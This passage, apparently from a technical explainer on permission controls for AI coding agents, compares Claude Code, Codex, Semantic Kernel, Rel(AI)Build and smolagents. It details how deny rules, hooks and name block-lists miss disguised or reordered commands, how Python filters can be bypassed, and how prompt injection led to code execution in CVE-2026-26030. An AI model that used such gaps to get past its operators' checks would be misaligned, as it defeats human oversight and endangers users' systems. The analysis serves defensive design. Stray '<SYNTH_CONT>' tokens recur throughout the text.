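| `cd packages/api && npm test && git status` | three acceptable commands in a combination that needs approval | asks |
| `npm test && git push` | an allowed command, then a denied one | refuses |
| `npm test &&` | an incomplete line | asks |

In the third row, the permission to run tests doesn't cover the installation. If the user approves the line and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule only for the part that needed approval. The agent can later run the installation alone or in another chain, as long as the rest of that chain is allowed.

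In the fourth row, Claude Code asks for approval even though moving to a folder, running the tests and checking Git's status are all fine separately. Git can run scripts that it finds in the folder where it starts, so changing the folder can change what an otherwise harmless Git command does. Rules that check one command at a time can't express this, so Anthropic had to add the combination as a special case.

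Even the first row is less certain than it appears, because `npm test` depends on the project's configuration file. Like the Python script in Cursor's example, that file may change, and the agent may be able to edit it.

### What text matching misses

A shell rewrites a command before running it. It replaces variables with their values and stars with matching filenames, and it can run an inner command and put the output in its place. Claude Code has to decide whether to allow the command before any of this happens.

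Suppose a user wants to prevent a set of effects *E*, such as publishing code, and *e*(*c*) is what the command *c* really does. The user wants to block the first of these sets, but a deny rule with the pattern *P* blocks the second:

- wanted: { *c* : *e*(*c*) is in *E* }
- blocked: { *c* : some part of *r*(*c*) matches *P* }

As in Cursor's case, *r*(*c*) is the harness's reading of the command. It differs from *e*(*c*) because people can write the same action in many ways, and no pattern covers them all. A better reading of the text reduces the difference but can't eliminate it, because *e*(*c*) also depends on things outside the text, such as the contents of a script. A filter that searches generated Python code for forbidden names has the same problem.

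In its documentation, Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is an allow rule meant to let a download program reach only GitHub, which fails to match several ordinary ways of writing a request to GitHub. That failure only causes an unnecessary prompt, but the same failure in a deny rule lets a command past the ban. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

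If a deny rule misses a command it was meant to block, the command normally still needs the user's approval in Manual mode. It runs without approval in bypass mode, and also in Manual mode if the user has allowed `Bash` as a whole and relies on deny rules to block the dangerous commands.

Like the "always ask" rule that some Cursor users wanted, they work better against honest mistakes than against an attacker who disguises a command.

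Claude Code is designed to be cautious when it is unclear whether a rule matches. If a command has settings written in front of it, an allow rule covers it only if those settings are on a list of safe ones, while a deny rule applies whatever they are. Similarly, if a link inside an allowed folder leads to a file elsewhere, an allow rule for files has to match both the link and the file, but a deny rule needs to match only one of them.

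Claude Code goes further for PowerShell, the usual shell on Windows. It builds a syntax tree, the structure a parser extracts from program text, and replaces common short names for commands with their full names, so one rule covers several spellings. The tree doesn't show what a separate script will do.

SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Adversa AI, which found that 10 of 11 popular agents had a mismatch between the text their command filters inspect and what the shell runs.

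### When a restriction must hold

Anthropic offers three alternatives for restrictions that matter: a dedicated tool, a hook and a sandbox. For web access, the dedicated tool is WebFetch, which takes a web address as its argument. A user can allow it for one domain with the rule `WebFetch(domain:github.com)`. The harness extracts the hostname from the address and compares it with the rule, and no shell rewrites the address before the comparison. A rule for a domain doesn't cover its subdomains, and a star at the end of a rule can't match past a dot, so an attacker can't register a longer domain that also matches.

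The domain rule governs only that tool. If the agent also has a shell, it can use other programs to reach any site. Anthropic suggests denying the common download programs, but says these deny rules have the same weakness as other rules matched against command text and need to be combined with the sandbox's network limits.

A hook receives the whole command and can apply any logic its author programs. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it can allow the command, deny it, ask the user, or, in an unattended run, defer the decision. If several hooks return different decisions, "deny" takes precedence. A hook can also rewrite the call. Claude Code then checks the new version against its permission rules, so a hook cannot turn an allowed command into a forbidden one unchecked.

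Anthropic's advice on hooks is somewhat circular. On its permissions page, Anthropic recommends hooks for inspecting commands more thoroughly than a rule can, but on its hooks page it recommends permission rules for a hard allow or deny. That second recommendation concerns an optional filter that decides when a hook runs. The filter uses the same patterns as permission rules, and Anthropic calls it "best-effort", although it runs the hook when it can't determine which commands a line contains. Without the filter, the hook checks every call to the tool, but a script has to run each time.

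A hook without a filter still has to interpret the command's text. Anthropic's sample script searches for one spelling of a forced deletion, so it is no better than a deny rule at recognising other spellings. Hooks are more promising as allow-lists that permit a small set of commands they can fully interpret and reject everything else.

Hooks can also miss actions they were meant to check. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, Claude Code doesn't offer the Bash tool, so a hook that watches only Bash never runs. When a user mentions a file in a prompt with the `@` sign, the harness normally inserts its contents without a tool call, so a hook on the file-reading tool doesn't run, although a deny rule for that file still applies. If a hook that calls a web service fails, the action continues by default, as it does in Cursor, but since version 2.1.295 users can set Claude Code to block the action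 instead.

The remaining safeguard is the sandbox, which doesn't depend on interpreting the command. Anthropic's sandboxing page describes operating-system limits much like Cursor's, with a similar list of folders where a command may write by default. Network traffic goes through a program that runs outside the sandbox and keeps an allow-list of domains.

A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out a user's secret keys, and one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

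The sandbox also strengthens some of a user's existing rules. Without it, a deny rule on a file applies to Claude's own file tools and to shell commands that the harness recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. With the sandbox on, Claude Code adds the denied paths to the limits that the operating system enforces, so the script fails too. The University of Vermont recommends centrally managed deny rules for paths that Claude should never touch. Users can't override those rules, but without the sandbox a script could still read the files.

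Users can let sandboxed commands run without prompts or apply the normal permission rules to them as well. The second setting would suit the Cursor user who didn't want code to run without approval, even in a sandbox.

The sandbox also has gaps. It covers shell commands but not Claude's file tools, which are governed by the permission rules. Its network filter relies on the domain name a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let stolen data out. As in Cursor, the agent may ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, but an operator can disable this.

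If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Anyone who relies on the sandbox should use the setting that turns this warning into an error, since nobody will be there to read it when an agent runs overnight. In its guidance on isolation, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work. It suggests running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, whose limits also apply to the tools that the shell sandbox doesn't cover.

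## OpenAI Codex: rules matched against parsed commands

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a desktop app, a code editor, a terminal or OpenAI's cloud. Like Claude Code, it has rules that allow commands, forbid them or make the harness ask the user first. Its rules are narrower in scope than Claude Code's because, on a user's own machine, Codex runs commands by default in a sandbox, where most need no permission. According to OpenAI's *Rules* page, the rules control which commands can run outside the sandbox.

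Most of an agent's actions don't need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. A rule can allow or deny such a request in advance.

### A pattern is a sequence of arguments

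An operating system starts a program with a list of arguments, and Codex compares its rules with that list, one argument at a time. The documentation's sample rule concerns `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. It makes Codex ask before viewing a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Without its comments and optional parts, the rule is:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
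    decision = "prompt",
)
```

Each position in a pattern holds one word or a list of alternatives. If a command has the arguments *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, and *P*₁ to *P*ₖ are the sets of words that the pattern accepts at each position, the rule matches when

*m* ≥ *k*, and *c*ᵢ is in *P*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *k*

Anything may follow the last position. The sample rule comes with four commands as built-in tests:

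| Command | Should the rule match? |
|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888` | Yes |
| `gh pr view --repo openai/codex` | Yes |
| `gh pr view 7888 --json title,body,comments` | Yes |
| `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` | No |

The last command also views a pull request, but its third argument is `--repo`, where the pattern requires `view`. Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule, so it can catch a misspelled pattern before anyone relies on it.

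Codex compares arguments, which avoids some mistakes that are easy to make with Claude Code's text patterns. A Codex pattern can't match part of a word, and it has no `*` wildcard that could skip over options in the middle of a command.

Codex runs a command outside the sandbox without asking if the decision is `allow`, asks every time if it is `prompt`, and blocks the request if it is `forbidden`. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, even if another rule is more specific. One of OpenAI's sample rules forbids `grep` and tells the agent to search files with `rg` instead. Neither program normally needs to run outside the sandbox, so `forbidden` rules presumably apply inside it too.

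If a rule has no decision, Codex treats it as `allow`. This is a poor default because an author who means to forbid a command but forgets to include the decision lets it run without limits.

When a user adds a command to the allow-list in the terminal interface, Codex saves a rule in the user's personal rules file. Codex may also propose a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposed prefix carefully. Rules stored in a project load only if the user trusts the project's Codex configuration, so rules in downloaded code can't grant permissions unnoticed.

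### Chains that Codex splits

Agents often pack several commands into one line and pass it to a shell such as Bash. The argument list then has only three entries: the shell's name, an option, and the whole line as a single piece of text. A rule about `git` would never match, because the list starts with `bash`. Codex therefore gives Bash and two similar shells special treatment. OpenAI's example is a line that prepares files for a Git commit and then tries to delete everything on the machine:

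`["bash", "-lc", "git add . && rm -rf /"]`

Suppose the user has a rule that allows `git add`.

1. Codex recognises the shell and extracts the line of text.
2. A parser called tree-sitter produces the line's syntax tree.
3. Codex checks that the line contains only plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, which it does.
4. Codex splits the line into `["git", "add", "."]` and `["rm", "-rf", "/"]`.
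5. It compares each part with the rules. The user's rule allows the `git` command, but no rule allows the deletion.
6. The strictest result applies to the whole line, so Codex doesn't automatically allow any of it.

### Scripts that Codex leaves whole

Codex doesn't try to split a line that uses more advanced shell features, such as variables, wildcards, loops, output redirection, and command substitution. Instead, it compares the rules with the original list of three arguments, in which the whole script is one argument.

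Codex is safer not interpreting these scripts because, as with Claude Code, their text alone doesn't determine what the shell will run. If Codex misinterpreted a script, an unlisted command could get permission to run outside the sandbox. An allow rule for `git add` therefore covers only lines that Codex can reliably split into separate commands.

Suppose a user allows `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]` and has a `prompt` rule for `["git", "push"]`:

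| Command | What Codex compares with the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `gh pr list && gh pr view 7888` | two allowed commands | runs outside the sandbox |
| `gh pr list && git push` | an allowed command and one that needs a prompt | asks |
| `gh pr list && npm test` | an allowed command and one that no rule covers | no automatic permission |
| `gh pr list > list.txt` | the whole script, because it sends output to a file | no automatic permission |

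Codex cautiously withholds automatic permission from the harmless command in the last row, which saves a list to a file. A command without automatic permission can still run in the sandbox, or Codex can ask to run it outside. Many of the scripts that Codex doesn't split into separate commands need only the project's files, so they run in the sandbox without interrupting anyone.

The same choice is less cautious for bans. A rule that forbids `rm` doesn't match a list that starts with `bash`, so going by the documentation, it doesn't cover a deletion inside a script that Codex leaves whole. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* page has a sample rule that helps by requiring approval for any command that starts with `bash`, `sh` or `zsh`. Codex splits simple chains into parts that no longer start with a shell's name, so this rule should mostly affect the scripts that Codex couldn't split.

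### How rules, approvals and the sandbox divide the work

An `allow` rule in Codex spares the user a prompt and removes the operating system's limits on the command. Cursor's allow-list also removes those limits in Auto-review mode, whereas an allow rule in Claude Code's Manual mode only spares the user a prompt.

In teaching slides on agent permissions, UT Austin reduces the subject to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Codex has a separate setting for each, and rules make exceptions for particular commands:

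| Control | What it settles | Main options |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | where commands can write and whether they can use the network | `read-only`, `workspace-write`, `danger-full-access` |
| Approval policy | when Codex stops to ask | `untrusted`, `on-request`, `never` |
| Rules | what happens to commands with a given prefix | `allow`, `prompt`, `forbidden` |

For a folder under version control, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Under these settings, an agent fixing a bug can edit the project's files and run its tests without asking. Programs the tests start inherit the sandbox's limits. Staging the changes for a commit requires an allow rule or an approval, because it writes to the project's `.git` folder, which the sandbox keeps read-only. `gh pr view` also requires one, because the sandbox has no network access by default.

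The `untrusted` policy is closer to Claude Code's Manual mode. Codex automatically runs only read-only operations that OpenAI considers safe, and asks about the rest. Under `on-request`, users can turn on Auto-review, which has a separate model answer eligible requests for them. For unattended runs, an operator can choose which kinds of prompt Codex rejects automatically, including those from `prompt` rules.

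The sandbox also protects the rules. It keeps a project's existing `.codex` folder read-only, and the user's personal rules are normally outside the folders the agent can write to. This partly meets Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, but a command running outside the sandbox could still change those files.

### Which limits remain when a rule is wrong

If a ban fails to match a command, only the sandbox and the approval policy restrict it. With the recommended settings, the command can't write outside the project or reach the network without approval. It can still delete the user's uncommitted work, because the sandbox allows writing inside the project. Full-access mode has neither a sandbox nor approval prompts, so the command runs.

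An allow rule that covers too much is more serious, because the command runs without a prompt and with the user's ordinary access to the machine. A stricter rule, such as one set by an administrator, can still catch it, but the sandbox can't. The sandbox does limit the harm from a forgotten ban, so Codex users should take most care over what they permit. This reverses the usual advice about lists, which treats a forgotten ban as the dangerous mistake.

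The sandbox has been weaker at controlling what commands read. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its Codex users, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on a computer, however it was configured. By July, OpenAI's *Permissions* page described a newer system, still in beta, that can deny access to particular files, such as all those ending in `.env`. On Windows without its Linux layer, however, an administrator's ban on reading a file applies to Codex's own file tools but not to shell commands.

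In this newer system, a specific file entry overrides a broader one. A user can block access to the Documents folder but allow access to a single project inside it. The command rules can't make such exceptions because the strictest decision always applies. If macOS can't enforce the chosen limits, Codex doesn't run the command, whereas Claude Code by default runs it without the sandbox.

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex enforces limits on Mac, Linux and Windows. OpenAI built the sandbox so that Codex could work in a user's existing environment, and Bolin presents it as one layer of protection on top of the model's training.

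### An allow-list for network destinations

Users who turn on network access for commands can restrict it to certain domains. A proxy, a program that relays the traffic, then compares each destination with the list. It permits no outside destination until the user adds one, and a denied domain stays blocked even if another entry allows it. The patterns distinguish a domain from its subdomains:

| Pattern | Covers `example.com` | Covers `api.example.com` |
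|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Yes | No |
| `*.example.com` | No | Yes |
| `**.example.com` | Yes | Yes |
| `*` | Yes | Yes |

A lone star permits every public site that no deny entry covers, which turns the allow-list into a block-list. The proxy is also off by default. Turning on network access without turning on the proxy gives commands unrestricted access, so deny by default depends on both settings.

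Even a correct domain list can't guarantee where a connection goes, because whoever controls a domain name can change its IP address, perhaps to one on the user's private network. Codex looks up the address before allowing a connection and blocks names that lead to private addresses or that it can't look up. The address could still change between the check and the connection, so OpenAI says the check reduces this risk without eliminating it. OpenAI advises anyone who expects such attacks to add controls at a lower level of the network.

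The domain list applies to sandboxed commands and any programs they start. MCP servers and commands approved to run outside the sandbox have separate controls, according to the *Permissions* page. An allow rule for a download program would therefore probably exempt that program from the domain list too.

Web search is separate too. By default, Codex searches a store of pages that OpenAI has already indexed instead of fetching live ones. This reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

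### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the company's internal deployment of Codex. Its sample rules let Codex view and list pull requests without approval. They also permit `get`, `describe` and `logs`, which engineers use to investigate faults by inspecting Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

OpenAI chose commands that read without changing anything, but reading also has risks. The `get` permission covers every kind of resource an engineer's credentials can reach, which may include stored passwords. A pull request can contain text from an outsider, so viewing one can expose the agent to prompt injection. The rules limit direct damage to these systems but leave both risks to other controls.

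The sample network policy allows OpenAI's own subdomains and a Microsoft login service, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Unfamiliar domains require approval. The Pastebin ban would be redundant under a strict allow-list, but it is useful here because a reviewer might otherwise approve a request to send something there.

Staff can't override settings that OpenAI defines as requirements. These permit the read-only and workspace sandboxes but not full access, and they restrict web search to stored pages. Administrators can include command rules among the requirements, but only with the decision `prompt` or `forbidden`. These rules combine with the user's own, and the strictest decision applies, so a central rule can only narrow what an agent may do. Unlike ordinary rules, central rules must state a decision, which avoids the risky default.

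Companies can store requirements in OpenAI's cloud, and Codex fetches them when a user signs in. If the fetch fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without them, according to OpenAI. Administrators can also put requirements in a file on each machine, which is safer for limits that must hold during an outage.

If an administrator lists the permission profiles that staff may use, Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. But it permits features such as browser use unless an administrator turns them off, so a company that wants deny by default throughout has to review the feature settings whenever Codex gains a new feature.

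OpenAI also keeps logs of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the connections that the proxy allowed or blocked. When security software reports unusual activity by Codex, another AI agent reads these logs to work out what the user had asked for, and passes its analysis to the security team. The logs are especially useful for commands with an allow rule, since those commands run without anyone reviewing them first. OpenAI gives no figures for harmful commands caught or missed, so its account doesn't show how well the configuration works.

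### Prefixes that are too narrow or too broad

The main weakness of exact prefixes is that reordering a command's arguments can stop a rule from matching. In the sample rule's fourth test command, `--repo` is moved forward, so the rule doesn't match even though the command still views a pull request. When an allow rule fails to match in this way, the only harm is an unnecessary approval request, but when a `prompt` rule fails to match, it doesn't trigger the prompt that the rule's author wanted. Codex would still have to ask if the network were off, but if the user has given the sandbox access to GitHub, the command may run without approval.

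A shorter pattern, `["gh", "pr"]`, matches both versions, but it also matches the commands that merge and close pull requests. This is acceptable for a rule that requires approval, but an allow rule with this pattern would let the agent merge code without approval.

On its *Auto-review* page, OpenAI recommends narrow prefixes such as `["cargo", "test"]`, which runs a Rust project's tests, over broad ones such as `["python"]`. It says broad rules "often erase the very boundary" the reviewer should guard. An agent can write a Python program in the project folder without approval. If a rule allows `python`, the agent can then run that program outside the sandbox without approval too, so the user has in effect granted full access.

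OpenAI's narrow example, `cargo test`, has much the same problem as `npm test` because it also runs files that the agent can edit. The *Permissions* page warns that a sandboxed command can write files that other tools may later run outside the sandbox. Most tests run well inside the sandbox and need no rule. If they need to write to one more folder, making that folder writable in the sandbox grants far less access than an allow rule. A command such as `gh pr view` is a better candidate for an allow rule, because its behaviour depends mostly on GitHub's program and much less on files that the agent can edit.

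## Semantic Kernel: a filter of forbidden names on generated code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In February 2026, Microsoft invited Semantic Kernel users to migrate to the newer Microsoft Agent Framework. A flaw in the Python version of Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030, arose because one of its search tools turned the model's arguments into a program. The check on that program looked for forbidden names.

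Microsoft explained the flaw in May 2026 with the example of an agent that finds hotels. A user asks for hotels in Paris, and the model requests the tool `search_hotels` with the argument `city="Paris"`. The framework first discards every record for another city, then ranks the rest by how closely their meaning matches the query. To discard the other cities, it put the model's value into a line of Python:

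`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a small unnamed function. This one takes a record, `x`, and returns true if its city is Paris. The framework passed the line to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

The model supplied only the word `Paris`, but an attacker could influence that word through prompt injection. The framework inserted it without ensuring that Python would treat all of it as data, so an attacker could supply a value that Python would partly parse as code.

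Developers used to write filters by calling a function named `equal_to` with a field and a value, which software can compare without running new code. Microsoft (2025) replaced this system with lambda expressions in June 2025, calling them type-safe and highly expressive. Lambda expressions help developers who write elaborate filters themselves, but the hotel search needs only one comparison.

### What the validator checked

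The framework's developers had foreseen that someone might smuggle code into a filter, so they put a validator in front of `eval`. It parsed the line into a syntax tree, and the check then had three parts:

1. It refused anything other than a lambda expression, which ruled out import statements and class definitions.
2. It searched the tree for names and attributes on a list of dangerous ones, such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`, and refused the filter if it found any.
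3. It ran whatever remained in an environment without Python's built-in functions.

The lambda rule is a kind of allow-list, but a very loose one, because a lambda's body can contain almost any expression. Protection depended mostly on the block-list, with the restricted environment as a backup.

The design failed because its developers wrongly assumed that these checks covered every way for an expression to reach a dangerous function.

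As a result, if an agent used this search tool with its default settings, an attacker who could inject a prompt could run programs on the agent's host machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, rates the severity at 9.9 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.39.4 as affected. Microsoft says the model worked as intended when it translated language into a tool call, and advises developers to treat any tool parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

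### Three lists of what is permitted and one of what is forbidden

The repaired validator still reads the syntax tree, but Microsoft describes four layers of protection, most of which now list what a filter may contain:

| Layer | What it does | Kind of list |
|---|---|---|
| Node types | accepts only safe constructs, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values | permitted |
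| Function calls | accepts calls only to functions considered safe | permitted |
| Attributes | rejects certain names after a dot, such as those that lead into Python's class hierarchy | forbidden |
| Bare names | accepts only the lambda's own parameter, such as `x` | permitted |

Let *T* be the permitted node types, *F* the permitted functions and *D* the forbidden attributes. A filter *p* with the parameter `x` runs if it meets all four conditions:

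- types(*p*) ⊆ *T*
- calls(*p*) ⊆ *F*
- names(*p*) ⊆ {`x`}
- attributes(*p*) ∩ *D* = ∅

The first three conditions require everything in the filter to be on an allow-list, and the last requires that none of the filter's attributes be on a blocklist.

The hotel filter passes. Its tree contains a comparison of the attribute `x.city` with the literal `'Paris'`. It calls no functions, its only bare name is `x`, and `city` isn't a forbidden attribute. A filter that uses `os`, Python's operating-system module, fails the condition on bare names. The validator would reject any other unfamiliar name too, so nobody had to know that `os` was dangerous.

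The permitted lists matter more than the forbidden one because they also limit the harm from its gaps. If the developers leave a dangerous attribute out of *D*, the filter can read that attribute but should still need to call a function to do damage, and *F* limits which functions it can call. In the old validator, only the restricted environment limited the harm from a forgotten name.

The release history suggests that allow-lists alone may not have been enough. According to NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, but GitLab lists that version as vulnerable. GitLab describes the fix in 1.39.4 as a block on dangerous attribute names, and the security company Miggo interprets the code change the same way. If "inversed" refers to the switch from forbidden to permitted constructs, the allow-lists came first and the filter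 was still vulnerable until the block on attribute names was added.

That would make sense, because *T* must include attribute access as a type for any useful filter to read a field such as `x.city`. This entry is as coarse as the `git` entries on the shell allow-lists, since it covers both dangerous and harmless attributes.

The framework's developers can't write one list of allowed attributes for every application, because records have different fields, such as a city for a hotel or a price for a product. But the application's developer declares the fields of each record in advance, so the validator could accept those fields, perhaps with a few text operations, and reject all other attributes. The fourth condition would then also be an allow-list. This would be stricter, but it would also reject some elaborate filters that developers write themselves.

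Microsoft also describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in the framework's .NET version. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's Python code in a cloud sandbox, and a helper function copies files from there to the host machine. A developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool, which let the model choose where on the host to write a file. This was a harmful call on the allow-list, in both *A* and *H* as defined at the start. Microsoft removed the mark, so the model can no longer request the function. It also added an optional check that confines copied files to permitted folders when developers call the function from their own code.

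### Why a list of forbidden names stays incomplete

Microsoft calls block-lists inherently fragile in dynamic languages such as Python, where much of a program's behavior is determined only at run time. Two features of Python cause most of this fragility.

One weakness of banning names is that a program can reach the same function by several routes. Python treats functions and modules as objects, and objects hold references to other objects, so code can go from a value to its type, then to related types, and so on. Banning a function's usual name blocks only one of these routes. Removing the built-in functions has the same weakness, because it removes their names from the filter's environment but leaves the objects in memory.

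A program can also build text as it runs and use the result as a name, which a filter that inspects the code beforehand can't find. Ordinary programs do this all the time. For example, a reporting tool might let a user pick a column from a menu and then look up the column by that name, which appears nowhere in the code.

The author of a block-list can ban these features too, which helps, but harmless programs use many of them.

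Even a much more sophisticated filter would face a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, covers yes-or-no questions about what a program does rather than how its text looks. If the answer differs between programs, no general procedure can get it right for every program.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. Suppose one could. Take any program *p* that only does arithmetic, and write a new program that runs *p* and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file exactly when *p* finishes, so the checker could determine whether *p* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

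Safe filters are still possible. A checker that always gives an answer must sometimes be wrong, but its designer can choose which kind of mistake it makes. It could refuse every program that it can't show to be harmless, as an allow-list does, even though some of those programs would be harmless.

The theorem also does not apply to some small languages. An expression that contains only comparisons, boolean logic and arithmetic on ordinary values has no loops, so it always finishes, and a checker can work out everything it will do. The fix in Semantic Kernel moves filters towards such a language. In 1972, Anderson similarly distinguished users who could only send queries from users who could write general programs. Interpreters that permit only listed imports apply the idea to longer programs written by agents, but they allow much more of Python, so the programs are harder to check.

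### Harmless code that contains a forbidden word

A list of forbidden words also refuses some code that does nothing wrong. Suppose a filter bans `open`, the name of Python's function for opening files, and an agent writes code about shops. A filter that searches the text for those four letters makes more mistakes than one that looks for the exact name in a syntax tree:

| Harmless use of the letters | Text search | Search for names in the tree |
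|---|---|---|
| a comment explaining when shops open | refuses | permits |
| the quoted word `'open'` in a table of data | refuses | permits |
| a variable named `reopened` | refuses | permits |
| a field named `open` in each shop's record | refuses | refuses |

The tree separates names from comments and quoted text, but it doesn't show that the shop's `open` field has nothing to do with files. Based on Microsoft's description, Semantic Kernel's old validator would presumably have rejected a search for open shops for the same reason. The developer could rename the field, but would first have to work out why the search had failed.

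How often this happens depends on the code. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera et al., 2025) investigated whether models solve programming puzzles by remembering them. The researchers scrambled the text of LeetCode puzzles, asked five models for Python solutions, and ran each solution against two or three test cases. As a precaution, they blocked a list of potentially malicious keywords and imports, but the list never blocked a program.

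It would be easy to read this as good news about the filter, or about the models. But suppose a sample has *h* harmful programs and *m* harmless ones. If the filter catches a share *d* of the harmful programs and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the harmless ones, the number it blocks is

*hd* + *mf*

The strength of the filter is *d*. Solutions to puzzles about sorting and searching are unlikely to be harmful, so *h* was probably zero or close to it, which makes *hd* close to zero whatever *d* is. A perfect filter and one that misses every attack would both have blocked nothing. With ten harmful programs in the sample, the perfect filter would have blocked all ten and the useless one none.

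The count does give some information about *f*. The filter didn't interfere with short puzzle solutions, which was all the experiment required. An agent that manages files or calls web services would use far more of the words on such lists, so its *f* could be much higher.

The list's origins are another reason to expect little of it as a barrier. For its keywords and imports, the study cites *Keeping an Eye on Dangerous Python Modules* (Mertens, 2021), which was written to help security staff spot suspicious scripts. Mertens picks out modules that can record keystrokes, take screenshots or listen through a microphone, because they are unusual in scripts written by system administrators. An unusual import is a good reason for a person to look more closely, but it is a weaker basis for an automatic decision, since some legitimate programs take screenshots and a harmful program may need no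 unusual modules.

### Bans drawn from past attacks

The strongest case for block-lists is that some attacks are well known, and there is no good reason to let an agent repeat them. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, builds a block-list on this basis for Rel(AI)Build, a system that adds controls to existing coding agents, including Cursor and Claude Code. The list forbids shell commands and file writes that resemble software supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with code that many other projects use.

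Madatha presents each pattern as traceable to an incident. Three of the entries name one, while the others name only a class of attack. A selection shows the difference:

| What the list forbids | Incident or class of attack |
|---|---|
| passing a downloaded script straight to a shell | Codecov, 2021 |
| starting a process that detaches itself and keeps running | ua-parser-js, 2021 |
| writing to places from which the system starts programs automatically | xz-utils, 2024 |
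| installing a package from an arbitrary point in a project's history | a switch to a malicious dependency |
| redirecting the scripts that Git runs automatically | tampering by an untrusted project |

An entry that cites a past attack is easier to judge than a bare suspicious word, because an administrator can look up the attack, see whether the ban would have stopped it, and decide whether the ban is worth the inconvenience. The Codecov attack is closely connected to its ban, because attackers altered a script that customers routinely downloaded and ran. The connection is loose for xz-utils, where attackers hid a backdoor in a compression library that ran inside a program the system already used, so a ban on new startup entries would not have prevented the attack.

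The list of forbidden names is useful where an allow-list is impractical. Rel(AI)Build assigns each agent one of five permission levels, each with its own list of permitted tools, but the highest level, for agents that coordinate others, doesn't restrict tools. The bans still apply at that level. They also protect people who never write permissions, who seem to be the majority. Madatha found that only 31 of 6,145 configuration files for coding agents in public repositories declared what the agent was permitted to do.

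That count also gives a rare figure for false matches. The search for permission declarations produced 37 matches, and a manual check found that six, about 16%, were false. The sample is small, and the search used different patterns from the block-list. The figure is also a share of matches, so it doesn't show what share of harmless files the search wrongly flagged. The block-list will produce false matches too, because some legitimate software is installed by passing a downloaded script to a shell.

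Rel(AI)Build runs the check in a hook before each shell command. In Cursor, it sets the hook to block the command if the hook itself fails, which corrects the risky default described earlier. A second check scans the lines an agent has added to the project's files, and that phase of the work can't end until the scan is clean. This catches some code that the agent wrote to a file instead of typing as a command, though only after the file exists.

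Madatha tested the list on 20 commands and file paths written to match its patterns, and the system caught all 20. Unlike the puzzle study, this test had plenty of forbidden examples, but because they were written to match, *d* in the formula above had to be 1 unless the code was broken. Madatha acknowledges this and says the result does not show how well the list works in practice.

As long as the hook runs, such a list will refuse every command that matches a pattern, whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do. An AI reviewer can't guarantee this, because its verdict on the same command may vary. But the list may not stop the attack a pattern was written for, since someone can often get the same effect with a different form of command, as with Claude Code's deny rules. It also doesn't cover attacks that nobody has documented yet. Madatha notes that even a new variant of a known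 attack gets through until somebody adds a pattern for it, so the list needs continual maintenance.

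## smolagents and STELP: checks during a program and before it

Semantic Kernel let a model influence one line of Python inside a search tool. In smolagents, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face, the agent writes a whole Python program for every action, and its tools are functions the program can call. To search the web for three topics, the agent can write a loop that calls the search function three times, where other agents would send three separate tool calls. According to Roucher (2026) in *smolagents 1.25.0*, writing actions as code takes 30% fewer steps.

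The timing of a check matters more for programs than for single tool calls. A single call has no effect if the harness blocks it, but by the time the harness blocks a line of a running program, earlier lines may have already sent messages or changed records.

### An interpreter that checks each operation as it runs

smolagents can run these programs on the developer's own machine, using an interpreter that Hugging Face wrote for the purpose. As Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains, the interpreter parses a program into a syntax tree and carries out the tree's operations one by one, under these rules:

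- It imports a module only if the module is on an allow-list. The default list has eleven standard modules, for jobs such as mathematics, dates and text, and the developer can add others.
- It raises an error at any operation that its authors haven't defined.
- It blocks harmful modules that a program tries to reach through a permitted one.
- It limits the number of operations, and stops a `while` loop after a million rounds.

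The rules on imports and undefined operations deny by default. A Python feature doesn't work in this interpreter unless someone has added it, whereas Semantic Kernel's old validator passed code on to Python unless it recognised the code as dangerous.

If a program averages a list of prices, prints the result and then imports an unlisted module, the interpreter prints the average before it stops at the import, because it checks an import only when execution reaches it. A syntax error anywhere in the program would have kept it from running at all, because the parser reads the whole program first.

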